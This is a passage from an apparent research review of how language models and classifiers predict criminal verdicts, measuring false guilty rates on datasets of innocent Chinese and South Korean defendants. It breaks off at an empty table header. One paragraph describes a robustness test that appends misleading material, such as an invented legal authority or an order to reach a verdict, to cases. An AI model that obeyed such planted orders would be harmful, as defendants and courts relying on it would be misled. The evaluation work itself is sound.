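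The small language model Qwen3-8B classified both versions as guilty in 624 (54%) of the 1,147 pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for development. The rate for each type of edit can be estimated from its count and the make-up of the dataset.

| What the edit changed | Pairs judged guilty both ways | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| An element of the offence | 153 | 37% |
| Justification, such as self-defence or necessity | 185 | 91% |
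| Culpability, such as age or mental illness | 286 | 54% |

The model therefore missed about nine in ten justifications. It did better when the text stated that an element was false, but it still gave both cases the same verdict in more than a third of those pairs.

To test the effect of missing facts, Wang and colleagues made four versions of each of 270 further cases: one with the full facts, one missing only inessential details, one of similar length to the second but missing something the charge requires, and one containing only an accusation. The second and third versions control for length, which An and colleagues' deletions did not, and the labels come from legal review instead of the assumption that any missing fact means innocence. Qwen3-8B rejected the charge in only 3.3% of the sufficient texts in the larger of the two collections and 3.6% in the smaller, but it upheld the charge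 in 63.0% and 85.0% of the insufficient ones, respectively.

A related experiment used 1,150 convictions from CAIL2018. Given the full facts, Qwen3-8B found the charge established in 97.7% of them. Given only a sentence stating that the defendant was accused of the offence, it did so in 93.8%. The model's underlying score did rise with the amount of evidence. When Wang and colleagues subtracted a constant from every score, the model upheld only 0.2% of the bare accusations, but it also rejected 30.6% of the cases with full facts. Like Lawformer's probability of innocence, the score moved in the right direction but started so far towards guilt that the answer hardly changed.

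Wang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on 9,181 of the edited pairs. It reached a macro-F1 of 98.9% on unseen pairs but upheld every bare accusation. In its training pairs, every text that failed to establish the charge contained a fact in the defendant's favour, so the model could learn to uphold the charge unless it found such a fact. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the inserted facts. Jeong and Lee report that artificial innocent cases often contain such cues and that models overfit to them. Under either explanation, a system can score almost perfectly when facts are edited and fail completely when they are deleted, so both tests are needed.

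Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the strongest current models. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. They used templates to build 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, each an original and an edited version, and the model had to list the articles of law that applied after the edit. Where the edit should have changed the list, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right list 69.1% of the time. Instructions to work through the legal elements raised this to 70.8%, and worked examples to 73.6%.

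These figures are hard to compare with the knife and baton results. Many of the edits do not affect the charge. In one example, the defendant surrenders to the police, which adds Article 67, a rule on sentencing. The texts are also much easier to read than court files, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 in the real judgments that Chen and colleagues used elsewhere. Chen and colleagues break down the results by type of edit only for their own system. That breakdown covers 296 cases, 24 of which concern the defendant's mental state or role. The system's score for naming the specific offence was lowest on those 24, at 51.2%, but that is too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

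Chen and colleagues also tested whether predictions stay the same when they should, by appending misleading material to cases, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 returned an unchanged list of articles in only 5.7% of cases. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the misleading material, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Running each unedited case twice would show how often this happens. The reported rate at which the misleading material turned right answers into wrong ones, 56%, is even less informative, because the other figures imply that GPT-5.2 had the complete list right in only about 2% of cases before the material was added.

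A far larger test of facts that should not matter is Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and varied details such as the defendant's sex and ethnicity or the level of the court, which produced 177,100 versions, and asked 16 language models for the prison term. They left out offences in which a detail is legally relevant, for example the defendant's occupation in bribery cases. Their measure of inconsistency is the share of judgments in which changing a detail changes the sentence. For detail *l*, let *p* be that share and *w* a weight for the number of usable cases:

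inconsistency = Σ wₗpₗ / Σ wₗ

They then used regression to check whether the changes ran in a consistent direction, which would indicate bias rather than just noise. All the models were inconsistent, and the biases were strongest for demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

Small influences affect sentencing more easily than the choice of charge, so the result doesn't apply directly to charges. But the design checks that irrelevant details leave the answer unchanged, which the decisive-fact edit doesn't do. A program that never changes its answer passes every test with irrelevant details, and one that answers at random will drop the old charge after most decisive edits. Only a test that uses both kinds of edit on the same cases can detect both programs.

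## Testing the system on innocent defendants

Edited cases test whether a system's answer changes when the facts change, but not how often it would convict innocent people whom the police investigated. To measure that, researchers need innocent samples, which are test cases where the correct answer is that the defendant committed no crime or that no crime can be proved. They also need to score innocent and guilty defendants separately, because a system can have high overall accuracy and still fail to acquit innocent defendants.

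### Two error rates and the separation

The false guilty rate is the share of innocent samples that a system calls guilty. The false not-guilty rate is the share of guilty cases that it calls not guilty. When a charge classifier names any offence, that counts as calling the person guilty, even if it is the wrong offence. The two rates combine into one number:

separation = 1 − false guilty rate − false not-guilty rate

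A system's separation is the share of guilty defendants it convicts minus the share of innocent defendants it convicts. A perfect system has a separation of 1. A system that convicts both groups at the same rate has a separation of 0, and one that convicts innocent defendants at a higher rate than guilty ones has a negative separation. Medical statisticians call the same quantity Youden's index.

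Suppose three programs each judge 200 guilty and 50 innocent people. Program A convicts everybody. Program B ignores the facts and convicts four people in five at random. Program C uses the facts but makes mistakes.

| | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people cleared | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 80% |
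| Program B | 40 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.00 | 68% |
| Program C | 10 | 60 | 20% | 30% | 0.50 | 72% |

Program A is the most accurate, but only Program C can tell the two groups apart.

Separation gives the two errors equal weight, but criminal law does not. Jeong and Lee cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A program with a false guilty rate of 5% and a false not-guilty rate of 45% also has a separation of 0.50. So does a program with the two rates swapped, but a court should much prefer the first. Separation is therefore useful only alongside the two rates.

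### Where the innocent samples come from

Researchers have built four test sets with innocent samples, each from a different kind of source.

| Test set | Innocent samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAIL-I, by An and colleagues | 462 | Chinese decisions not to prosecute, reviewed by law students |
| LJPIV, by Zhang and colleagues | 1,130 | Chinese convictions, rewritten by a language model |
| Natural Innocent, by Jeong and Lee | 2,121 | South Korean acquittals |
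| PDP-Bench, by Lu and colleagues | Some of roughly 600 to 770 decisions not to prosecute | Chinese prosecutors' published decisions |

CAIL-I is the version of CAIL2018 on which An and colleagues trained their five models. They collected decisions not to prosecute from the Chinese prosecutors' website, but many of these were made for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as the defendant's death. Two law graduate students read each decision and kept the 462 in which the defendant was innocent. An and colleagues split these between training, validation and testing in the ratio 5:3:2, which leaves about 92 for testing.

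These cases have the considerable advantage of being real and checked by people with legal training. But An and colleagues report only overall scores, which barely depend on the innocent cases. "Innocent" is one of about 203 labels, so a classifier that never predicted it would lose at most half a point of macro-F1. Lawformer's macro-F1 of 83.8% is therefore compatible with a false guilty rate of 100%. Even if An and colleagues had published that rate, its margin of error would have been about ten percentage points either way, because it would have been based on only 92 cases.

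The guilty cases in CAIL-I come from court judgments and the innocent ones from prosecutors' decisions. A classifier could therefore learn to predict "innocent" whenever a text looks like a prosecutor's decision. This might partly explain why the models rarely predicted "innocent" in the deletion experiments, because the texts still looked like court judgments after An and colleagues removed an element.

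### Convictions that a language model rewrote

Real cases with innocent defendants are scarce, so Zhang and colleagues made their own for a dataset called LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts). It draws on CAIL2018 and two smaller collections built for finding similar cases, ELAM and LeCaRD. Half the cases are unaltered convictions, and the other half are convictions that a language model changed so that the defendant is innocent.

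Zhang and colleagues did the rewriting in three steps. First, they fine-tuned a language model on about 100 annotated cases and used it to pick out the sentences that bear on guilt, so that the rest of the text could stay unchanged. Next, they retrieved the law relevant to the charge and instructed a language model to alter the chosen sentences so that the defendant was no longer guilty, without stating that conclusion. Finally, they used a language model to look for contradictions and had five legal annotators check random samples.

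The five annotators worked in five rounds. In each round, every annotator drew 20% of the rewritten cases, and they corrected the faulty ones together. One fault was that the language model treated a fracture as a minor injury, when the law required something more like a scratch.

The grounds of innocence follow the three-stage theory. In three-fifths of the innocent cases, the conduct no longer meets the definition of the offence. In one-fifth, the defendant acted in self-defence or out of necessity. In the last fifth, the defendant is not culpable.

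DISC-LawLLM, whose training included 27,000 examples of judgment prediction, was the best of the legal language models that Zhang and colleagues tested. On the 560 test cases from CAIL2018, it was correct for 61.07% of the guilty defendants and 0% of the innocent ones. Its overall accuracy was 30.54%, while a program that always answered "innocent" would have scored 50%.

The model was right about 61.07% of guilty defendants, which required naming the correct one of 112 charges. It may have given the other 39% wrong charges rather than acquitting them. If it gave every defendant some charge, as Zhang and colleagues say such models do, then its false guilty rate was 100%, its false not-guilty rate was 0% and its separation was zero.

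Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to training only on convictions. The wording of the basic prompt may also have contributed, because it supplies the facts and then asks for a charge. When they told Qwen2-7B, a general language model, to pay attention to innocence, its accuracy on the same cases rose only from 29.82% to 35.18%, so the wording explains only a little of that model's failure.

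### A likely error in the labels

Zhang and colleagues treat defendants as not culpable if they are too young, cannot recognise or control their actions because of mental illness, or are deaf, mute or blind. The third condition is almost certainly a mistake, because Article 19 of China's Criminal Law affects only the punishment, and a blind thief is still guilty of theft. The translations from the National People's Congress and the legal document collection Refworld agree on this.

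The CAIL2018 test cases include 280 innocent samples, of which a fifth, or 56, rest on culpability. Each of these was randomly assigned one of the three conditions. If the conditions were assigned equally often and the annotators did not remove the faulty cases, about 19 of the 280 defendants are guilty under Article 19. A system that applied the article correctly would then show a false guilty rate of nearly 7% even if it made no mistakes.

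The training cases would contain about 37 such samples, so a model trained on them learns to acquit defendants because they are blind. The prompt for the culpability stage contains the same rule. Anyone using LJPIV should remove these samples or relabel them as guilty, and correct the prompt.

### Real acquittals from South Korea

A system that does well on rewritten cases may have learned to recognise the rewriting. Jeong and Lee tested this with Natural Innocent, a set of 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions from South Korean criminal courts. In 1,464 of the acquittals an element of the offence was missing or unproved, in 431 the defendant had a justification, and in 226 the defendant was not culpable. All the judgments come from trial courts, because in South Korea these courts establish the facts and describe them most fully. Jeong and Lee also used the set to evaluate a method that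 gives the defendant a simulated lawyer.

Jeong and Lee selected the acquittals by keyword search. They searched for the standard phrase for lack of proof, for issues such as a simple failure to repay a debt, which courts must distinguish from fraud, and for terms such as "self-defence" and "victim's consent". A police investigator then checked which of the three stages each case belonged to. Because of the keywords, the set probably contains a larger share of cases with a recognisable legal issue than a random sample of acquittals would.

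The table compares Qwen2.5-7B, a small general language model, before and after fine-tuning on the LJPIV training cases. Before fine-tuning, the model had only a prompt that listed the elements and asked the three questions in order.

| | Rewritten CAIL2018 cases | Rewritten ELAM cases | Natural Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without fine-tuning** | | | |
| False guilty rate | 53.21% | 56.40% | 84.49% |
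| False not-guilty rate | 3.93% | 5.60% | 9.99% |
| Separation | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| **Fine-tuned on rewritten cases** | | | |
| False guilty rate | 9.29% | 47.60% | 82.93% |
| False not-guilty rate | 27.14% | 2.40% | 50.12% |
| Separation | 0.64 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

The fine-tuned model predicted convictions for 9.29% of the innocent defendants in new cases of the kind it had trained on. It did so for 82.93% of those in the South Korean cases, only slightly fewer than before fine-tuning.

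The negative separation would mean that the model convicted a larger share of innocent defendants than of guilty ones. This result is uncertain, because the two error rates imply an F1 score of 0.23 for the innocent cases and Jeong and Lee report 0.29, so at least one of the figures is wrong. But if the false guilty rate of 82.93% is correct, the separation would be only 0.17 even if the model had recognised every guilty defendant.

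Jeong and Lee conclude that the model overfitted to artificial signs of innocence. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the false guilty rate rose from 9.29% to 47.60% on the innocent ELAM cases (middle column), which came from the same rewriting process and should contain the same signs. ELAM's texts are nearly twice as long and come from a different collection, and these differences were apparently enough to remove most of the improvement. The South Korean test also changed the language, the law and the type of innocent case. Testing the model on real Chinese acquittals or non-prosecutions would separate these causes.

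### How rewritten cases give themselves away

The rewritten cases may still contain shortcuts. In LJPIV, all of the innocent texts and none of the guilty ones contain passages written by a language model, so a classifier could separate them by style, without any knowledge of the law. The inserted facts are also repetitive. Zhang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models recognised innocence more accurately when it rested on justification or lack of culpability than when an element was missing. They explain that the first two grounds look much the same from one charge to the next, whereas a missing element depends on the offence.

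The inserted facts can also be bizarre. In one rewritten case that Jeong and Lee reproduce, a man chokes his wife to prevent her from jumping off a building. He continues until she stops reacting, then locks the door behind him because he thinks she has fallen asleep and fears that somebody might come in and hurt her. A real defendant's file is unlikely to read like this, and a model can learn to associate such strained explanations with acquittal. The man's innocence is also doubtful, since choking somebody until she stops reacting could well be negligent homicide.

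They contrast this with a real case in which two men argued in a car. The passenger, the stronger of the two, got out, kicked the door and punched the driver in the eye and chest. The driver grappled with him, they fell, and the passenger hit his head and later died. A reader has to work out from the order of events that the driver was defending himself.

Even this text contains a hint of the verdict, because it states that the driver acted to restrain his attacker. A prosecutor accusing him is unlikely to have written that, so it probably reflects the court's findings. Jeong and Lee describe removing personal details from the judgments but do not mention removing wording that reveals the verdict. Any such wording should have made the acquittals easier to recognise, so it does not explain the high false guilty rates.

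The fault in LJPIV could be fixed fairly easily. A language model could reword sentences in the guilty cases too, without changing the legal result, so that style no longer distinguishes the two halves. The guilty cases could also include defendants who narrowly miss a ground for acquittal, such as one who turned sixteen the week before the theft, or one who struck back an hour after the attack had ended. A model that acquits whenever a text mentions the defendant's age or an attack would get these cases wrong.

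### Similar separation, different errors

Jeong and Lee gave the same prompt to two other small models, without fine-tuning, and the results on Natural Innocent show why a false guilty rate means little by itself. Llama-3.1-8B convicted far fewer of the innocent defendants than Gemma-2-9B (36.73% against 90.19%), but it also acquitted far more of the guilty ones (45.08% against 1.16%). Their separations were 0.18 and 0.09, so both models were close to guessing. The main difference was that Llama answered "not guilty" far more often.

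Two commercial models of the time, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, convicted 59.71% and 76.75% of the innocent defendants with this prompt. Jeong and Lee do not report how often these models found guilty defendants not guilty, so it is unknown how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

The public version of the dataset, described on Hugging Face's *Natural Innocent* page, differs slightly from the one used in the experiment. It has 3,200 cases, of which 1,976 are acquittals. Acquittals that rest on culpability have fallen from 226 to 98, while those that rest on a missing element have risen from 1,464 to 1,479. The revised labels count the required mental state as an element of the offence, whereas the original search put 87 cases with the keyword "no intent" under culpability. Jeong and Lee probably moved many of these.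 The change affects scores for identifying the reason for an acquittal more than the false guilty rate, since a defendant who lacked intent is innocent under either label.

### Chinese prosecutors' decisions

PDP-Bench (short for "prosecution decision prediction") contains real Chinese cases from the stage at which most innocent people leave the criminal process. Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 published decisions from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges and every province-level region of mainland China. The system being tested receives details of the suspect, the procedural history, and the facts with a list of the evidence, and must predict one of four outcomes.

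| Outcome | What the prosecutors concluded | Is the suspect innocent? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | The evidence proves a crime that calls for punishment | No, in their view |
| Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence | The evidence does not prove the crime | Yes, under the presumption of innocence |
| Statutory non-prosecution | The conduct is not a crime, or the law rules out liability | Usually |
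| Discretionary non-prosecution | There was a crime, but it is too minor to need punishment | No |

The third outcome is the closest to innocence, but it also covers suspects who have died and offences that are too old to prosecute. The fourth might apply to a blind thief if the prosecutors decided that punishment was unnecessary. Lu and colleagues also report scores for a simpler choice between prosecution and non-prosecution, but this doesn't separate the guilty from the innocent, because non-prosecution includes both people whose punishment the prosecutors waived and people who did nothing wrong.

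To prevent leakage, Lu and colleagues kept the prosecutors' reasoning out of the input and removed giveaway statements about the strength of the evidence. They also replaced "defendant" and "non-prosecuted person" with "suspect", because Chinese prosecutors use the first term for people they have charged and the second for people they have not.

Two sources of hindsight remain. Where a document gave several versions of the facts, Lu and colleagues kept the one that the prosecutors had confirmed. The procedural history also records whether the prosecutors sent the case back to the police for further investigation. Lu and colleagues define a decision of insufficient evidence as one that follows such an investigation, so without one that outcome would be unlikely, whatever the facts. Prosecutors know the procedural history too, so a model can legitimately use it to forecast their decision. But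 correct predictions based on it are little evidence that the model can weigh evidence. Running the test again without the procedural history would show how much the models depend on it.

### How models from early 2026 performed

Lu and colleagues tested seven language models between February and April 2026. They also gave the same models 4,000 cases from CAIL2018 and asked for the charge, which makes it possible to compare how the models name an offence with how they decide whether to prosecute. The last two columns give the F1 score for statutory non-prosecution, first on the whole benchmark and then on a 100-case subset with 25 cases per outcome.

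| Model | Charge prediction, macro-F1 | Four outcomes, macro-F1 | Statutory non-prosecution, all cases | Statutory non-prosecution, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 | not tested |
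| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | not tested |

Every model except the weakest scored lower when predicting the four outcomes than when predicting more than 200 charges. Lu and colleagues conclude that the new task is harder. That is plausible, but macro-F1 depends on the number and rarity of the labels, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the difference in difficulty. The models' training data may also have included CAIL2018, which has been public since 2018.

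The published scores imply that between 83% and 87% of the cases in PDP-Bench are prosecutions, so a program that always answered "prosecution" would be right that often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the seven, was 87% accurate on the four outcomes. It was far more useful than such a program because it recognised many of the other outcomes, but the accuracy figures hardly show this.

One of the Gemini errors that Lu and colleagues describe involved a village officer who falsified records to obtain 47,550 yuan in land compensation. Gemini classed the officer as a state functionary, for whom corruption starts at 30,000 yuan, and recommended prosecution. The prosecutors found that this particular task did not make the officer a state functionary. The offence for company personnel applied instead, and because it starts at 60,000 yuan, there was no crime. The outcome depended on the subject element,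 the element whose removal changed the older classifiers' predictions least.

In another case, an official certified that a nephew's sheep farm met the conditions for a 100,000-yuan subsidy when it did not. The prosecutors decided they could not prove that the official intended to take the money, because the official denied it and had never controlled the funds. Given the same evidence, Gemini treated the official's part in the application as proof of intent.

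### Why the balanced scores are higher

Gemini's F1 score for statutory non-prosecution was 0.56 on all the cases and 0.85 on the balanced subset. The model had not improved. F1 combines recall with precision, and precision depends on how common the outcome is. Let π be the share of cases with the outcome, *r* the share of those cases that the model finds, and *f* the share of all other cases to which it wrongly gives the label. Then

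F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)f)

A hypothetical model correctly labels 80% of statutory non-prosecutions and wrongly gives that label to 4% of other cases. It classifies two sets of 1,000 cases.

| | 250 statutory non-prosecutions | 20 statutory non-prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found | 200 | 16 |
| Other cases wrongly given the label | 30 | 39 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 87% | 29% |
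| F1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The model behaves the same way in both sets, but the second has far more other cases to mislabel and far fewer correct answers to outweigh the mistakes, so F1 falls by almost half. The effect is reversed for a common outcome. Gemini's F1 for prosecution was 0.92 on the full benchmark but 0.75 on the subset. The error rates *f* and 1 − *r* do not depend on π in this way, and neither does separation, which is 0.76 in both columns if the other cases count as the opposite group.

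Real data are a little less tidy because the subset also changes the mix of the other cases. The subset is also small, with only 25 cases per outcome, so each case accounts for four percentage points of recall. Lu and colleagues ran each case eight times, but this did not increase the number of different cases tested.

Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less from the balanced subset. It probably missed most of the statutory non-prosecutions, because its score should have risen sharply if false alarms had been its main problem. Adding legal definitions of the four decisions to the prompt raised its score on the subset from 0.44 to 0.60, so some of the misses came from misunderstanding the categories. When Lu and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, its score on the subset rose from 0.54 to 0.78, but it fell to 0.59 at the highest setting. Published scores should therefore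 be accompanied by the prompt and settings used.

Lu and colleagues prefer the unbalanced set because they think test data should have the same proportions as the cases a system will handle in use. This is right in principle, but they acknowledge that prosecutors publish decisions not to prosecute much less often than indictments, so the benchmark has the proportions of the published record. Nationally, prosecutors declined to indict about one person in five in 2025, compared with 13% to 17% of cases in PDP-Bench, and the balance between the three kinds of non-prosecution may differ more. Publishing *r* and *f* for each outcome would let readers calculate the F1 score for any mix of outcomes.

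For the simpler choice between prosecution and non-prosecution, the scores on the balanced subset imply that GPT-5.4 recommended prosecution in roughly 25% of the cases that prosecutors had dropped, and non-prosecution in roughly 9% of those they had pursued. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates are roughly 20% and 7%. Both models leaned towards prosecution, but the 25% and 20% figures are not false guilty rates, because prosecutors considered the defendant guilty in a third of the dropped cases.

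The usual kind of legal training lowered scores. LawLLM-7B, a model from the DISC-LawLLM project, scored between 0.04 and 0.09 on the three kinds of non-prosecution, while Qwen2.5-7B, the general model that Lu and colleagues compared it with, scored between 0.20 and 0.30. This agrees with DISC-LawLLM's failure on LJPIV, and this test used real innocent cases.

The scores date from early 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all seven in the table. The cases are public, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model, preferably with decisions that prosecutors published after that model's training ended.

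### Memoranda for prosecutors

In practice, a prosecutor may use a language model to draft legal analysis without ever asking it for a verdict. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, examine prosecutorial bias in the analysis that such models write. They note that companies already sell tools that produce a first draft of possible charges and legal memoranda, promising to cut a day's work to an hour. Lu and colleagues describe the study as an analysis of the models' default tendency to favour prosecution. Pulvino and colleagues call for evaluation protocols, higher professional standards and regulatory safeguards.

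A slanted memorandum is harder to measure than a wrong verdict. It may omit the fact that would have ended the case without ever stating that the suspect is guilty. For Chen, the passer-by who broke a motorcyclist's rib in self-defence, a memorandum could describe the injury correctly, cite the right article on intentional injury, and leave out who attacked first. A false guilty rate based on verdicts would not detect this omission.

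The innocent samples could still serve as a test. A researcher would give the model the file of someone prosecutors had cleared, ask for a neutral memorandum, and have a lawyer check whether it mentions the prosecutors' ground for dropping the case. The researcher would also need files in which prosecutors rejected the same ground for comparison, because otherwise a model that raised self-defence in every memorandum would get full marks.

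## Repairs and what they achieve

A developer can lower a system's false guilty rate without improving its legal judgement, simply by making it acquit more often. Suppose a system convicts 90% of guilty defendants and 80% of innocent ones, a separation of 0.10. If the developer turns half of its convictions into acquittals at random, the false guilty rate falls from 80% to 40%. But the system now convicts only 45% of the guilty, and its separation is 0.05. In general, if the system convicts a share *g* of the guilty and *h* of the innocent, and the developer reverses a share *s* of its convictions at random, then

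new separation = (1 − s)(g − h)

This is never higher than the old separation, *g* − *h*, if that was positive. So a repair that raises separation does more than acquit at random. But the model may still not check the elements, because a model that already gives guilty defendants somewhat higher scores can gain separation from a better threshold alone.

Masking giveaway phrases in the training data removes some shortcuts but doesn't add the missing innocent cases, so researchers have also tried to change how the model reaches its answer.

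### Building the elements into the model

FewShot, an early attempt at a repair, uses ten hand-chosen attributes. One of them covers violence, yet the model still predicted the original charge in most of An and colleagues' weapon edits. *Charge Prediction by Constitutive Elements Matching of Crimes* (2022) objects that such attributes take expert effort to define and never cover everything. It also argues that the text of a law article is too coarse, because one article can contain several charges. *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction* (2020) took descriptions of all four elements for 435 charges from a legal website and gave them to the model as background knowledge.

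The 2022 paper's system, CECP, also links individual sentences to elements:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into four vectors, one for each type of element. It also turns every charge's description of each element into a vector, and suppresses features that hardly vary from charge to charge.
2. A selection program picks the most relevant sentence for the conduct, then for the subject, the mental state and the object. It repeats this cycle until it has a preset number of sentences.
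3. A final network compares the chosen sentences with the element descriptions and names the charge.

The elements follow the order of an investigation, as in Gao Mingxuan's defence of the four elements, with the object last. The object can decide the charge. For example, stealing cables from a warehouse is theft, but stealing cables that carry communications is the offence of damaging communication equipment.

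Nobody labelled the sentences by element. The selection program learns by trial and error from a reward that depends on whether the final charge was right and how much the chosen sentences repeat one another. CECP outperformed competing methods on two collections of real cases, but this training doesn't require it to check elements. If "did not pay back money" helps to predict misappropriation, choosing that phrase is rewarded, whatever its legal relevance. If a file contains nothing about intent, the program still fills its quota with other sentences. The first step also suppresses whatever most charges have in common, such as a minimum age for the defendant.

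Li and colleagues made a similar choice deliberately. They built a graph linking charges to their elements and turned it into a bag of keywords that guides the model's attention. They then gave less emphasis to some of the elements, because lawyers can tell fraud from theft by the "fraudulent act" or "stealing act" alone. This is sensible if the defendant committed one of the two offences, but the elements given less emphasis may be the ones that would clear an innocent person.

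*JUREX-4E* (2025) presents element descriptions that legal experts wrote for 155 charges. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to choose, from a set of similar charges, the one whose elements matched the facts of a case. Adding the experts' descriptions to the prompt raised accuracy from 88.72% to 93.05%. Descriptions written by a language model produced most of that gain, scoring only 0.65 and 0.70 points lower than the experts' descriptions.

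The experiment covered three groups of similar charges and had no "innocent" option. Theft is still the best available answer when the choice is between theft and robbery and the case is the man who takes a wallet to keep it safe for its sleeping owner. Adding a "none of these" option and some cases in which one element is not met would be an easy way to test whether the descriptions also help a model predict acquittals.

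### Three questions and training on innocent cases

Zhang and colleagues turn the three-stage theory into three prompts. The first asks for the charge, or for a finding of innocence. The second asks whether the defendant acted in self-defence or out of necessity, and the third asks whether age, disability or mental illness rules out responsibility. The system names a charge only if the second and third answers are both "no". Those two questions can therefore turn a charge into an acquittal but never the reverse, so acquittals are bound to rise somewhat even if the answers are poor.

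Jeong and Lee tested prompts of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B without any training, using the rewritten CAIL2018 cases. They also had the model first list the subject, object, act and mental state. The separations in the rest of this section are calculated from the two error rates they report.

| Prompt | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.64% | 70.36% | 0.00 |
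| List of elements | 56.07% | 21.79% | 0.22 |
| Three questions | 17.86% | 78.21% | 0.04 |
| Both | 53.21% | 3.93% | 0.43 |

The separations suggest that listing the elements helped the model tell guilty defendants from innocent ones, although Jeong and Lee conclude that it makes the bias towards guilt worse, because the false guilty rate nearly doubled. With the plain question, the model convicted 83 of the 280 innocent defendants and 83 of the 280 guilty ones, so its low false guilty rate reflected no ability to tell them apart. Listing the elements made it convict more defendants in both groups, but most of the additional convictions were of guilty ones. The three questions alone did little except produce more acquittals. Combining them with the list of elements worked best, though the model could still barely separate the two groups in the real South Korean cases.

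Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants. One version learned to give a single answer, and the other learned to answer each of the three questions. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2-7B, with F1 scores in brackets. The model did not train on the ELAM or LeCaRD collections.

| Version | CAIL2018 | ELAM | LeCaRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain question | 29.82% (27.14) | 22.40% (15.88) | 22.50% (21.58) |
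| Untrained, three questions | 50.71% (32.68) | 38.60% (18.46) | 42.50% (31.68) |
| Trained, single answer | 82.68% (60.62) | 58.20% (18.40) | 52.50% (8.15) |
| Trained, three questions | 86.96% (67.42) | 68.00% (23.53) | 56.25% (20.22) |

The three-question version was right in 86.96% of new cases from the familiar collection, but in only 68.00% and 56.25% of cases from the other two. Answering "innocent" every time would score 50% on all three.

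LeCaRD has 80 cases, 40 with innocent defendants and 40 spread over as many as 30 charges. The published accuracy of 52.50% therefore means 42 right answers, two more than a program that always says "innocent" would get. The published F1 of 8.15% is close to the score of a hypothetical model that acquits all 40 innocent defendants, names two offences correctly, and wrongly acquits the other 38 people. If each of those two offences occurs only once, that model has an F1 of 1 for both, 0.68 for "innocent" and 0 for the other 28 charges, which averages 8.6% over the 31 labels.

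Before training, Qwen was less than half as accurate as it was afterwards, but its F1 was 21.58 because it could name a fair number of offences. Training apparently replaced most of those answers with "innocent". The scores don't prove this, since the trained model may have given some guilty defendants the wrong charge, but Baichuan2-7B ended up with the same accuracy and an F1 of 7.89, which fits the explanation. Training on the three questions avoided the worst of the problem. Qwen's F1 stayed near its original level, and it gave 45 right answers.

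On the familiar cases, dropping the third question lowered Qwen's accuracy from 86.96% to 77.86%, and dropping the second as well lowered it to 69.29%. Defendants who are not culpable make up 10% of those cases, and defendants with a justification another 10%, so each question helped the model identify most of the defendants it was meant to identify. A model would produce this result if it really checked age and self-defence, but also if it had learned to spot the repetitive sentences that the rewriting inserted, especially as the third question lists the same conditions that Zhang and colleagues had written into the defendants' profiles. The second explanation fits better with the South Korean test, which a model fine-tuned on these cases failed.

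### A defence lawyer at each stage

Jeong and Lee's own repair, called OBJECTION, needs no training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer, following different prompts. It first extracts the subject, object, act and mental state from the facts, for use in the first stage. Each of the three stages then has three steps:

1. As judge, the model gives an initial judgment on that stage's question, with reasons.
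2. As lawyer, it reads the facts and the judgment and argues for the defendant. If it has nothing to argue, it answers "No Objection".
3. As judge again, it reads both and gives a final judgment. The prompt tells it to accept only defence points that are consistent with the facts.

If a stage ends in the defendant's favour, the system acquits and skips the remaining stages.

Jeong and Lee discuss a killing from November 2019. A 76-year-old man lost money at cards in the defendant's home, argued with other players, and came back at 2:26 a.m. with a knife. He shouted that he would kill the defendant and gave him shallow cuts on the abdomen and elbow before somebody took the knife away. The defendant knocked him down, knelt on his neck and called the police, then called again six minutes later to ask where they were. The man kept struggling and making threats, and the defendant stayed on his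 neck for about ten minutes in all, until the police came. The man died of asphyxiation.

At the second stage, the model's first output was that the killing was not justified, on the grounds that the danger had ended once the attacker was unarmed and on the floor, and that ten minutes of pressure on an old man's neck went beyond necessary defence. Its output in the role of lawyer cited the continuing struggle and threats and the two calls, and attributed the ten-minute restraint solely to how long the police took. The model's judgment then changed to justified.

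Most of this argument rests on the file, except for the model's assertion, as lawyer, that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the attacker. According to the file, somebody else had apparently just disarmed the attacker and might have helped to hold him. The final judgment nevertheless accepted that there was no reasonable alternative. The example shows that a defence argument can change the verdict, but it is weaker evidence that the model tests the argument before accepting it.

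The next table shows the results on Natural Innocent, the collection of South Korean judgments. The first row for each model shows the results for the prompt that combines the list of elements with the three questions. Debate-Feedback is a rival method in which several copies of the model, all given the same instructions, discuss the case.

| Model and method | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate | Separation |
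|---|---|---|---|
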